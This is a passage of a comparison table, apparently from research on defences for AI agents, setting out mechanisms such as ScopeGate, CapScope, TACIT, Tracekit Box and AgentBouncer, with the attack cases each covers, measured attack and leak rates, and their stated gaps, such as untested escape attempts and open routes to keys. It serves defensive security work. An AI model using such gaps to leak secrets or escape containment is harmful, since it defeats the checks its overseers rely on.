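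| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack inspection or context variable | Which code is asking | Direct call in Case 2 | No experiment on agents | Other routes to the key stay open |
| ScopeGate | Each call's arguments | Case 1, and Case 3 if every payment goes through it | 0 of 48 disguised requests and 0 of 29 adaptive attempts allowed | Small tests by one author, and the operator must maintain the list |
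| CapScope | Which agent made the call | Case 1, if different agents read and pay | Attacks succeeded in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 under a shared policy | Doesn't protect secrets or check a value passed between agents |
| TACIT | Which capabilities a program holds | Case 2 and the callback in Case 3 | No leaks in 131 trials for each of two models | Doesn't control outside programs or check a payee |
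| Tracekit Box | Everything that leaves a virtual machine | Case 2 | 13 of 13 scripted tests passed | No test with an agent trying to escape |
| Effect analysis with small sandboxes | What a tool's code can do | Case 4, mainly for careless tools | 6 of 6 decisions correct | Preliminary, and works only for Rust |
| AgentBouncer | A tool's requests to the operating system | Parts of Cases 1 and 4 | Attack success fell from 99.4% to 10.6% | Relies on a language model's judgement |
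| Separate copies with limited data | Which data each copy of a tool receives | Leaks to other destinations in Case 4 | Leaks in 0 of 153 runs | Doesn't stop harmful commands to an approved service |
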